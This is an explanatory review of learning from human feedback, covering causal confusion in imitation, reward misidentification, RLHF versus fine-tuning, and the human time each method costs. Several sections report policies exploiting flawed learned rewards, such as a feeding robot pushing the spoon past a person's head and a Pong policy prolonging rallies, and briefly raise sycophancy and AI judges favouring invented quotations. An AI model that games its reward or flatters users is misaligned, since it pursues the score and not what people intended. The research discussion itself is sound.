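A policy trained to copy a person can also rely on something that accompanies the person's action but does not cause it, a problem called causal confusion. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict most of the recorded braking from the light alone and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood next to it in training.

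De Haan and colleagues tested for causal confusion by training pairs of policies with identical networks on the same demonstrations. One policy in each pair also received the previous action as input, which in the video game Pong appeared as a small number on the screen. Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action helps predict the next. The Pong policy that had the number predicted unseen expert actions better than the one without it but played worse.

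They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's recent path fitted unseen recordings better than a policy without it, but the first policy covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. These figures varied widely between runs. In both cases, the policy that drove worse was more accurate on unseen recordings, which is the usual check on a cloned policy.

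As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then find which inputs to keep by running the network with different subsets and measuring the task reward, or by asking the expert about states where different subsets produce different actions. They report that the second approach needs far fewer questions than DAgger.

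Takeovers should help too, because they can show the person braking while the light is off. But if the person brakes for two seconds at ten steps per second, the light is off for only the first step and on for the other 19. Training a policy to copy the whole takeover therefore mostly repeats the old correlation. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a different kind of human data, records of where people look, to reduce causal confusion in cloned policies.

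A reward model can be confused in the same way. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons for three simulated robot tasks. They generated the comparisons automatically from a known reward, so the data contained no human errors. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the known one.

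| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the known reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where the reward model predicts unseen comparisons well but produces a bad policy when optimised. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. A spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth might score −10 under either rule, and a spoon at the mouth would score 0. But a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth would score −10 under the distance rule and +10 under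 the signed rule. The trained robot tried to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even past it.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45 points and gave 3 to the policy that usually reached the target, so the problem was the reward, not a failure to optimise it. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speeds of the joints, greatly improved the results. Accuracy on unseen comparisons was again a poor guide to the robot's behaviour, and in some tests it rose while the behaviour got worse.

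Causal confusion harms a cloned policy in whatever states the policy happens to reach, whereas optimising a learned reward steers the policy towards states where that reward is too high, which is how over-optimisation happens. Tien and colleagues recommend covering more kinds of behaviour in the data and collecting feedback interactively.

A policy trained on a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, so it may fail in new situations even where the reward still applies. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and policies learned to run right instead of fetching it.

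### Does a reward model add anything?

Most comparisons between imitation and RLHF change both the feedback and the training method. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) kept the feedback the same and asked why a separate reward model should help.

A reward model is computed from people's comparisons, so it can't contain more information about what they want than the comparisons do, and it may contain less. During reinforcement learning, it scores new responses from the policy that no person has judged, so these scores add no information about what people want beyond what the reward model has already learned.

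Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, provided that optimisation is perfect and the reward model and policy can represent the same set of scoring rules. In the earlier example of a 77% preference for response A over B, optimising the fitted reward with a KL penalty of weight 1 made A about 3.3 times as likely as B. Direct fitting gives the same ratio, because 0.77/0.23 is also about 3.3.

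In practice the results differed when Swamy and colleagues trained small open language models called Pythia to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version with DPO on the human comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair for DPO. Both versions started from the same policy and used the same optimiser and settings. GPT-4o chose the second version's summaries more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this lead stayed roughly constant when they reduced the amount of data.

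They then looked for evidence against several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The version with a reward model trained for longer | Both versions took the same number of training steps |
| It stayed closer to the earlier policy | Both versions used the same form of penalty for moving away |
| Extra examples made the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of examples with posts from another dataset barely changed the result |
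| Reward models make better use of varied comparisons | A reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single policy's summaries |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which the explanation doesn't account for |

None of this rules the explanations out completely, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge.

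### Checking and producing

They favour the explanation that a rule for checking a result can be simpler than a rule for producing one, and that neural networks learn simple rules from less data. For example, checking a route means confirming that it reaches the hospital without using a closed road, while producing one requires the right choice at every junction.

Imagine a town with 200 junctions, each with three exits. A policy picks one exit at each junction, so there are 3²⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 10⁹⁵. If we know that the passenger wants the quickest route to one of the junctions, but not which one, there are only 200 possible rewards and, ignoring ties, 200 policies worth considering. Each comparison can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying the right reward takes at least 8 comparisons, while identifying the right policy among all 3²⁰⁰ takes at least 317.

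In this example, the reward model narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the turns. The reward model doesn't add information about the person. Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to restrict the search like this without first fitting a reward.

DPO doesn't get the same benefit, even though it learns a reward implicitly. Its score for each word depends on everything that might follow, so the score is a Q-value, the expected return from an action. Learning the right Q-values is as hard as learning the policy. In the town, that would mean learning how good each exit is at all 200 junctions.

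If this explanation is correct, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing a summary about as simple as judging one. Training with a reward model raised the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
- They replaced the judge's preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the policy's summary. A perfect checker would have to store the human summary of every post, and a policy with that list could simply copy it. Training with a reward model gave no improvement, although further DPO training did improve the score slightly.

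In the ordinary summarisation task, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at selecting summaries as one the same size as the policy, which also suggests that checking a summary is simpler than writing one.

These results support the explanation but don't settle it. The two-word test also changed the source of the comparisons and may have left less room for improvement. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate, in which case it would not help under most explanations. The experiments cover only summarisation with small models. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage in tasks that need long-range planning, but they did not test any.

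The explanation also implies that a preference for simple rules helps only if the intended objective is simple in the same way. In the feeding task, the signed difference was arguably a simpler rule than the distance, and it fitted nearly all the data.

### Judging what nobody can demonstrate

A policy that copies people can outperform them by averaging out their independent mistakes, but it can't discover a manoeuvre that nobody performed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* makes the similar point that policies trained on a fixed set of demonstrations may be unable to improve beyond what the data contain.

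Learning from judgements can take a policy beyond the person's own skill, as it did in RLIF when supervisors could recognise mistakes but performed the task badly. In the best-known early example using comparisons, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by having a person compare pairs of short clips. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. Controlling the robot's joints by hand would have been extremely difficult, but it is easy to see which of two clips looks more like a backflip. The result shows that a policy can exceed the person's skill this way, but not how reliably the method works for other tasks.

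*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then applied the approach to language models and compared it with supervised fine-tuning, the usual name there for cloning example responses. The examples were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. People preferred the summaries from an RLHF policy with 1.3 billion parameters to these examples 61% of the time, and preferred those from a fine-tuned model about ten times as large 43% of the time.

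The RLHF policy clearly surpassed the examples it started from. But the Reddit users wrote those examples casually, while the people who made the comparisons were paid and followed written criteria, so the experiment changed the quality of the human input as well as its form. It also doesn't show that the policy could surpass a careful writer.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large but had not been trained to follow instructions. They also preferred the responses of models trained with RLHF to those of supervised fine-tuned models of the same size.

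But RLHF began with the fine-tuned policy and then used additional human comparisons. The result shows that adding comparisons and reinforcement learning to demonstrations helps, but not which method would do better if people spent the same amount of time on each.

### Fine-tuning and RLHF on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF keeps its advantage under a distribution shift. They compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling, using versions of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against reference answers.

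The summarisation models trained on Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. RLHF beat fine-tuning on both, but all three methods' performance fell by about the same amount on news, so RLHF was not noticeably better at adapting.

The reward model generalised well to news summaries. Its agreement with human preferences fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and people also agree with one another less about these summaries. Best-of-16's performance dropped as much as that of the fine-tuned policy that wrote its candidates, so the problem was apparently in writing the summaries rather than choosing between them. This fits the idea that a rule for checking work can generalise better than a rule for producing it, at least in this task.

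Kirk and colleagues tested instruction following on two sets of unfamiliar prompts. On the easier set, a varied collection of questions and requests, the methods again lost similar amounts of performance. But when GPT-4 compared the models directly, RLHF's win rate against fine-tuning was about 3.5 percentage points higher than on familiar prompts. The harder set contained instructions with several steps that often depended on each other, and RLHF lost much less performance than fine-tuning there. The evidence that RLHF itself generalises better therefore comes mainly from the hardest shift.

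As with InstructGPT, the RLHF models were trained on more human feedback, including about 64,000 comparisons for summarisation. The experiment compares two common training procedures, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the reward model.

RLHF also reduced the variety of responses. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned ones, though they contradicted each other about as often. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

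Some loss of variety follows from the training objective. Kirk and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.05, at which the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a response over another that scores 0.2 points lower by e⁴, or about 55. Under the same formula, a stronger penalty should preserve more variety. But when they increased the penalty, the summaries for each post became even less varied, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

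A narrow range of good answers may be enough for a summary, but it is a real loss for story writing or for a policy that needs alternatives when its usual answer fails. Later work suggests that this loss is partly avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a curiosity bonus to the learned reward, and the resulting policies gave more varied responses than those trained with ordinary RLHF. GPT-4 also scored them higher on a set of unfamiliar questions. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that fine-tuning and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety, so the reward stage may not cause every loss of variety.

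The 2024 review *RLHF Deciphered* found no comprehensive comparison of how the two approaches change as models grow. Theory doesn't settle which one generalises better either. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. Their proof requires that the reward be a weighted sum of features and that the data cover those features well. The coverage condition leaves out cases such as a footpath that never appeared in the comparisons.

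### When a program gives the reward

Much of the debate in 2025 and 2026 concerned programmed graders, such as a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one. Several studies had concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning generalise from such problems, while fine-tuned models memorise them.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons with reinforcement learning gave fine-tuning too little data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem scored lower, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem.

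When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found, it performed almost as well as the model trained with reinforcement learning. It caught up when they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, to match the total number of attempts in reinforcement learning. They suggest that the failed attempts still contained useful steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rarer solution methods, which seemed to help on unfamiliar tasks.

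Fine-tuning on a mixture of solutions from two models did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of the mixture came from the model that reinforcement learning had already trained. Fine-tuning could copy that model's solutions and generalise as well as it did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that imitation can generalise with suitable data, but weaker evidence that it could replace reinforcement learning.

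Some of the original gap may have come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, one fine-tuned model scored 1.1%, far below the 10% or so expected from guessing. It probably failed to give its answers in the required format.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also found that the content of the demonstrations mattered. Fine-tuned models relied on the fixed wording of their training instructions, but when the researchers varied the instructions and added worked reasoning to the examples, fine-tuning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on their decision-making tests.

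Programmed rewards can reduce variety as well. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved a mathematics model's success on a single attempt but made its answers less varied. After reinforcement learning, there were also more problems that the model couldn't solve in any of several attempts than after fine-tuning.

These measures can diverge. Suppose one policy always solves six of ten problems and never solves the other four, while a second has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first has twice the success rate on a single attempt. With eight attempts at each problem, the first still solves 60% of them, while the second solves about 94%.

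Variety can therefore fall even without a learned reward model. But these studies mainly compare optimisation with imitation. They provide little evidence about whether a reward fitted to human judgements carries over to new situations, because the program's rule was correct for the training problems from the start.

### New roads and new robot tasks

Driving research offers only limited evidence on generalisation. Peng and colleagues tested PVP on road scenes it had not trained on, so its success there wasn't just memory of particular roads. But the scenes came from the same simulator, with similar traffic and the same goal. The policy had to drive around unfamiliar bends, but it was not tested on situations where a familiar action had become wrong. The main comparison also included no reward fitted to human judgements.

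The robot experiments bear less directly on generalisation. Luo and colleagues tested their robot arms on tasks the arms had already practised, as did Mo and colleagues, so the success rates mostly measure how well the arms learned those tasks. Tien and colleagues showed how a learned reward fails when optimisation reaches unfamiliar states, but they didn't test whether a good reward still works when the task changes.

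A closer test would use the same takeovers to train a copied policy and to fit a reward, then close some roads. Researchers could compare the unchanged copied policy with a new policy trained on the old reward and the new map. They would also need to test the copied policy after some new corrections, since a few takeovers at the barrier might be enough to teach it the detour.

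## How much human work each approach needs

Papers usually report human work as a number of labels, meaning the steps that a person controlled or the pairs of clips that a person judged. These counts are easy to record, but they don't measure how long anyone worked. Correcting the car a few times at the barrier sounds like less work than judging thousands of pairs of clips, but label counts alone can't confirm that.

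### What a label count leaves out

In one experiment by Peng and colleagues, PVP learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from 1,200 steps of human control, in a session of 20,000 steps that took 16 minutes. If the steps were evenly paced, the person drove for about one minute and watched for the other 15. The person had to keep watching because a supervisor must anticipate a mistake to take over in time.

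A comparison also takes more than a click, since the person has to view and understand both outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people needed a while to understand even very short clips, and that for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less so per frame, so the team settled on clips of one to two seconds. Text can take far longer to judge, and Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes for a single program.

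Human time is therefore a better measure than the number of labels. The skill the person needs, the risk to people during training, and how useful the data remain afterwards also matter.

| Measure | Interventions | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | The whole supervised session, including the watching | Viewing and judging both outputs |
| Skill required | Spotting mistakes in time and, for most methods, doing the task well | Recognising the better result |
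| Risk borne | Someone can prevent a crash, but may have to sit in the car | The judge is safe, but cannot prevent a crash |
| Reuse of the data | Corrections can train later policies | A reward model can score new outputs, but the comparisons go out of date |

The difference in skill shows in how the researchers prepared people. Peng and colleagues' five participants all had a driving licence and video game experience, and they practised until they had completed at least ten successful runs before the main experiments. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors one or two sentences about each task.

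How well the data can be reused is harder to compare. According to Lambert, preference data work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a dataset becomes less useful as models change. He notes that example responses written by people don't have this restriction. Corrective actions probably fall in between. Steering away from the kerb is a good response to drifting, whichever policy caused the drift, but a better policy may rarely drift, so the example may be less useful for training it.

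### One driving run and one Atari game

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of unit matters. With a gamepad, PVP reached roughly the human driver's return after 37,000 steps, which took about one hour of continuous supervision. Christiano and colleagues used about 5,500 comparisons for each Atari video game, and their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over an average comparison:

- 5,500 × 3 seconds = 16,500 seconds, or about 4.6 hours
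- 5,500 × 5 seconds = 27,500 seconds, or about 7.6 hours

Christiano and colleagues report a maximum of 5 hours, near the lower end of the range. The driving run took between an eighth and a fifth as much human time as the Atari run, although it looks almost seven times as large when counted in steps and comparisons.

The tasks are so different that these figures show only orders of magnitude. Both methods needed hours of human work rather than minutes or weeks. The results varied too, with Atari policies trained on human comparisons ranging from one that never passed the first level of Qbert to one that beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at the racing game Enduro. The backflip took far less of people's time than an Atari game, so the task can affect the amount of human work as much as the type of feedback does.

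An hour of supervision is also more demanding than an hour of comparisons, because a supervisor has to pay attention continuously, while a judge can stop between any two pairs. Peng and colleagues limited each supervision session to one hour and gave participants at least three hours of rest afterwards. Several judges can also share the work of comparing, though Christiano and colleagues suspect that inconsistency between contractors hurt some of their results.

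The balance shifts toward the reward model when training is long. At the pace of the gamepad run, supervising the million steps given to standard reinforcement learning would take 27 hours. Christiano and colleagues instead asked for comparisons at a rate that fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps so far. At that rate, the third and fourth million steps together require about as many comparisons as the second million. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

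### What tires a supervisor

The user study by Peng and colleagues suggests that time spent driving is a poor measure of how hard supervision feels. The table gives the five participants' average scores out of 5, where compliance means how well the car followed their intentions. The last column comes from the main driving comparison.

| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress (higher is better) | Steps under human control |
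|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 76% |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 79% |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 48% |
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 37% |

People drove far more with IWR than with HACO but found IWR much less stressful. IWR scored only 0.2 worse than PVP on stress, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with five participants.

HACO's policy chooses its actions partly at random, which makes the car jitter. A supervisor normally judges where a car is heading from its last few movements, but jitter makes those movements a poor guide, and any twitch might be the start of a real mistake. When Peng and colleagues added randomness to PVP in the CARLA simulator, participants said that the car oscillated and that they struggled to react when it suddenly veered off. They also had to drive for 12,300 steps instead of 6,600.

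However, the questionnaire may have influenced the scores. It listed oscillation, unexpected behaviour and having to teach the same thing again as sources of tiredness, and PVP is designed to reduce all three.

Even when the car drives smoothly, the supervisor has to keep predicting what it will do next. Cai and colleagues consider this a significant mental burden, and their method displays the car's predicted path partly to relieve it.

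### When the machine asks for help

A system that calls the person only when it needs help could spare them most of the watching. One approach trains several policies and measures how much their proposed actions differ. If three policies for driving a car all propose steering about 2 degrees left, the car continues without help. If one proposes 10 degrees left, another straight ahead and the third 8 degrees right, the system calls the person.

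ThriftyDAgger, an imitation method, requests human help when a situation is unfamiliar or the policy seems unlikely to finish the task from there. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (2025) uses a learned value function to reduce how often the person has to step in. Cai and colleagues still count it among the methods that require someone to monitor the policy throughout training, so reducing interventions may not reduce the time a person spends watching.

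Suppose a car encounters 1,000 situations and makes a mistake in 20 of them. An alarm that catches 80% of the mistakes and also goes off in 5% of the other situations calls the person 65 times. The person is free the rest of the time, but four mistakes happen when nobody is watching. These are likely to be mistakes the policy makes confidently, so the training data lack the corrections the policy most needs.

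The system also learns less about the person if an alarm calls the supervisor only when the system is unsure. When a supervisor is watching, their not intervening is at least weak evidence of approval, but the absence of an alarm means only that the system was confident. RLIF would then be learning from when the alarm goes off instead of when the supervisor chooses to step in.

Handing control to a person can also be dangerous. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 70 metres in the five seconds that someone might need to look up and understand the road. A robot arm can often stop and wait, so it is much better suited to asking for help. Peng and colleagues accept that systems that ask for help save labour, but warn that they expose people inside a self-driving car to significant risk. Cai and colleagues add that engineers have to design the rule for requesting help separately for each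 task.

### Supervising a robot at work

In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) let the person decide when to intervene because they wanted every task to succeed while the robot was already in use. Their system, Sirius, starts with a policy cloned from a few demonstrations. An operator watches the robot work and takes over when necessary, while a new policy trains on all the data collected so far.

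Sirius copies the recorded actions but gives them different weights. Each weight is the share that a type of data should have in training, divided by its actual share. Suppose the data consist of 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 10% robot actions just before an intervention, and 60% other robot actions:

| Type of data | Actual share | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
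| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before an intervention | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

The third row covers 15 steps, or about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time. Sirius ignores these steps so the policy doesn't copy the mistakes that led to the takeover.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. The share of steps under human control fell over successive rounds in all four tasks, and fell further than with IWR. By the third round of gear insertion, the robot worked by itself most of the time.

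But the operator can spend more time working even as the share of steps they control falls. Each round continued until the operator had supplied a fixed number of corrective steps, equal to a third of the steps in the original demonstrations. If that number is 1,000, a round lasts 5,000 steps when the operator controls 20% of them and 20,000 steps when the operator controls 5%. The operator therefore watches the robot for 4,000 steps in the first case and 19,000 in the second, in addition to the 1,000 steps of correction.

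The robot completes more work in the longer round, so each finished task needs less correction. The operator would save watching time only by supervising several robots at once or relying on an alarm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Sirius requires constant monitoring and that the percentage of interventions is a simplistic measure of workload. Only one operator supervised each task, so the results may reflect that person's habits.

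Sirius provides better evidence on reusing intervention data. In the two simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues limited the stored data to 500 runs, which was 15% of the total in one task and 30% in the other. When they discarded the runs with the fewest interventions first, the policy trained about twice as fast as with all the data and performed at least as well. Runs with many interventions therefore remained useful in later rounds, even after much of the other data was discarded.

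### Getting more from each comparison

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) calls comparisons an inefficient way to get information from people. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If people choose wrongly with probability p, the most it can provide is

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

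With an error rate of 12.8%, each comparison provides at most about 0.45 bits of information. At four seconds per comparison, an hour of work provides at most about 400 bits.

Many comparisons provide much less than one bit of information because the reward model can already predict the answer. If it correctly gives one clip a 99% chance of being preferred, the answer provides only about 0.08 bits on average. Active query selection is meant to avoid such pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random, possibly because people also find some of those pairs hard to judge.

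Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate uncertainty with a single reward model by checking how quickly the training loss rises when the roughly 500 parameters in its final layer change. If the loss hardly rises, many parameter values fit the comparisons, so the scores are uncertain. The algorithm picks a response that scores well under one plausible set of values. It pairs this with another strong response, one whose chance of winning is especially uncertain, or one that balances strength and uncertainty.

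They trained a small language model with 70 million parameters as the reward model and measured how often it predicted the preferred response:

| Comparisons used | Random pairs | Best version of active selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 63.5% |

In both of Cercola and colleagues' experiments, where guessing would score 50%, all five versions of active selection beat random pairs, but the best version differed between experiments. Random pairs also scored slightly lower with more data, which suggests that single runs are unreliable. Another model supplied the preferences instead of people, and the experiments evaluated only the reward model, not a policy trained on it. Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from choosing comparisons by disagreement within an ensemble, so it remains uncertain how much human work active selection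 would save.

Users can also save time by judging many clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces an interface that arranges clips by similarity and lets the user choose the better of two groups. If the groups contain eight and five clips, the system turns this judgement into eight pairs, with every clip in at least one pair.

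Ten people experienced in reinforcement learning trained a one-legged robot using both the group interface and ordinary pairwise comparison, spending 21 minutes on each. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. The average reward was also higher with the group interface (1,043 against 648), but not statistically significantly so. Participants found the group interface more mentally demanding.

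The count of extra preferences is also misleading, because eight pairs from one judgement contain less information than eight separate judgements. In simulations where the algorithm chose the groups, group comparisons led to worse policies than the same number of preferences from ordinary pairs. When a simulated user chose the groups, the results were slightly better than with ordinary pairs, though again not significantly. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting people look for useful comparisons themselves. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and expect the design to scale poorly to language models.

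### Scoring outputs that nobody has checked

Comparisons for language models can be expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, which he considers small, with deliveries over six weeks. The buyer has to write detailed instructions, discards much of the early batches, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari game required $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing.

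Once trained on human comparisons, a reward model can score new outputs without further human work, but those unchecked scores can be wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training in the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The labels came from the game's true reward, so human error wasn't the cause. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes reduces this problem but requires more human work.

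Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons. Lambert reports that many new teams use AI feedback or an existing reward model to avoid collecting human data, and that the mix of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is not publicly known. Developers can also create some pairs without a judge, because the prompts determine which response is preferred. For example, a developer can ask for a poem in which every sentence starts with g, then ask for the same poem without that rule. The first response is then treated as the better answer to the request with the rule.

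People still have to check whether the AI's preferences match their own. If a person needs one minute per pair, judging 100,000 pairs would take about 1,670 hours, while checking a random 500 of the AI's choices would take just over 8 hours. If the person agrees with 80% of those choices, the true rate of agreement is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%. But if only 1% of the pairs contain an invented quotation, the sample will include about five of them. That is too few to show whether the AI favours responses with invented quotations, a bias that training could greatly amplify.

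### Feedback from ordinary use

People also give feedback while using a product for their own purposes. Lambert describes chatbots that show two responses or collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and image generators that offer several pictures to choose from. Companies use people's choices to fine-tune the generators. Giving this feedback takes users little extra time, and they know what they wanted better than a hired judge would.

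An edit can provide more information than a thumbs-up. Suppose an assistant drafts an email and the user deletes a flattering opening before sending it. The edited email is an example that a policy can copy. The user also evidently preferred it to the original draft, so developers can use the two versions as a comparison to train the policy directly or to fit a reward model.

Takeovers work the same way when an AI agent acts on a computer as they do in human-gated driving. If the agent is about to delete the wrong folder, the user can stop it and type the correct command. The developer then has the rejected action, the corrective action and the moment of the takeover. The user would have made this correction anyway, but they also bear the risk of losing the folder if they look away.

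Edits can be misleading, however. If the user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" because a colleague has just moved the meeting, the draft was correct when the assistant wrote it. Training on this edit would teach the model to guess a fact it could not have known. An unedited email is ambiguous too, because the user may have approved it, sent it without reading it or never sent it.

Lambert also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the response, since this may encourage sycophancy. A developer who pays for comparisons can give the two jobs to different people. In ordinary use, the same person almost always does both, as when ChatGPT's users rated its answers to their own questions.
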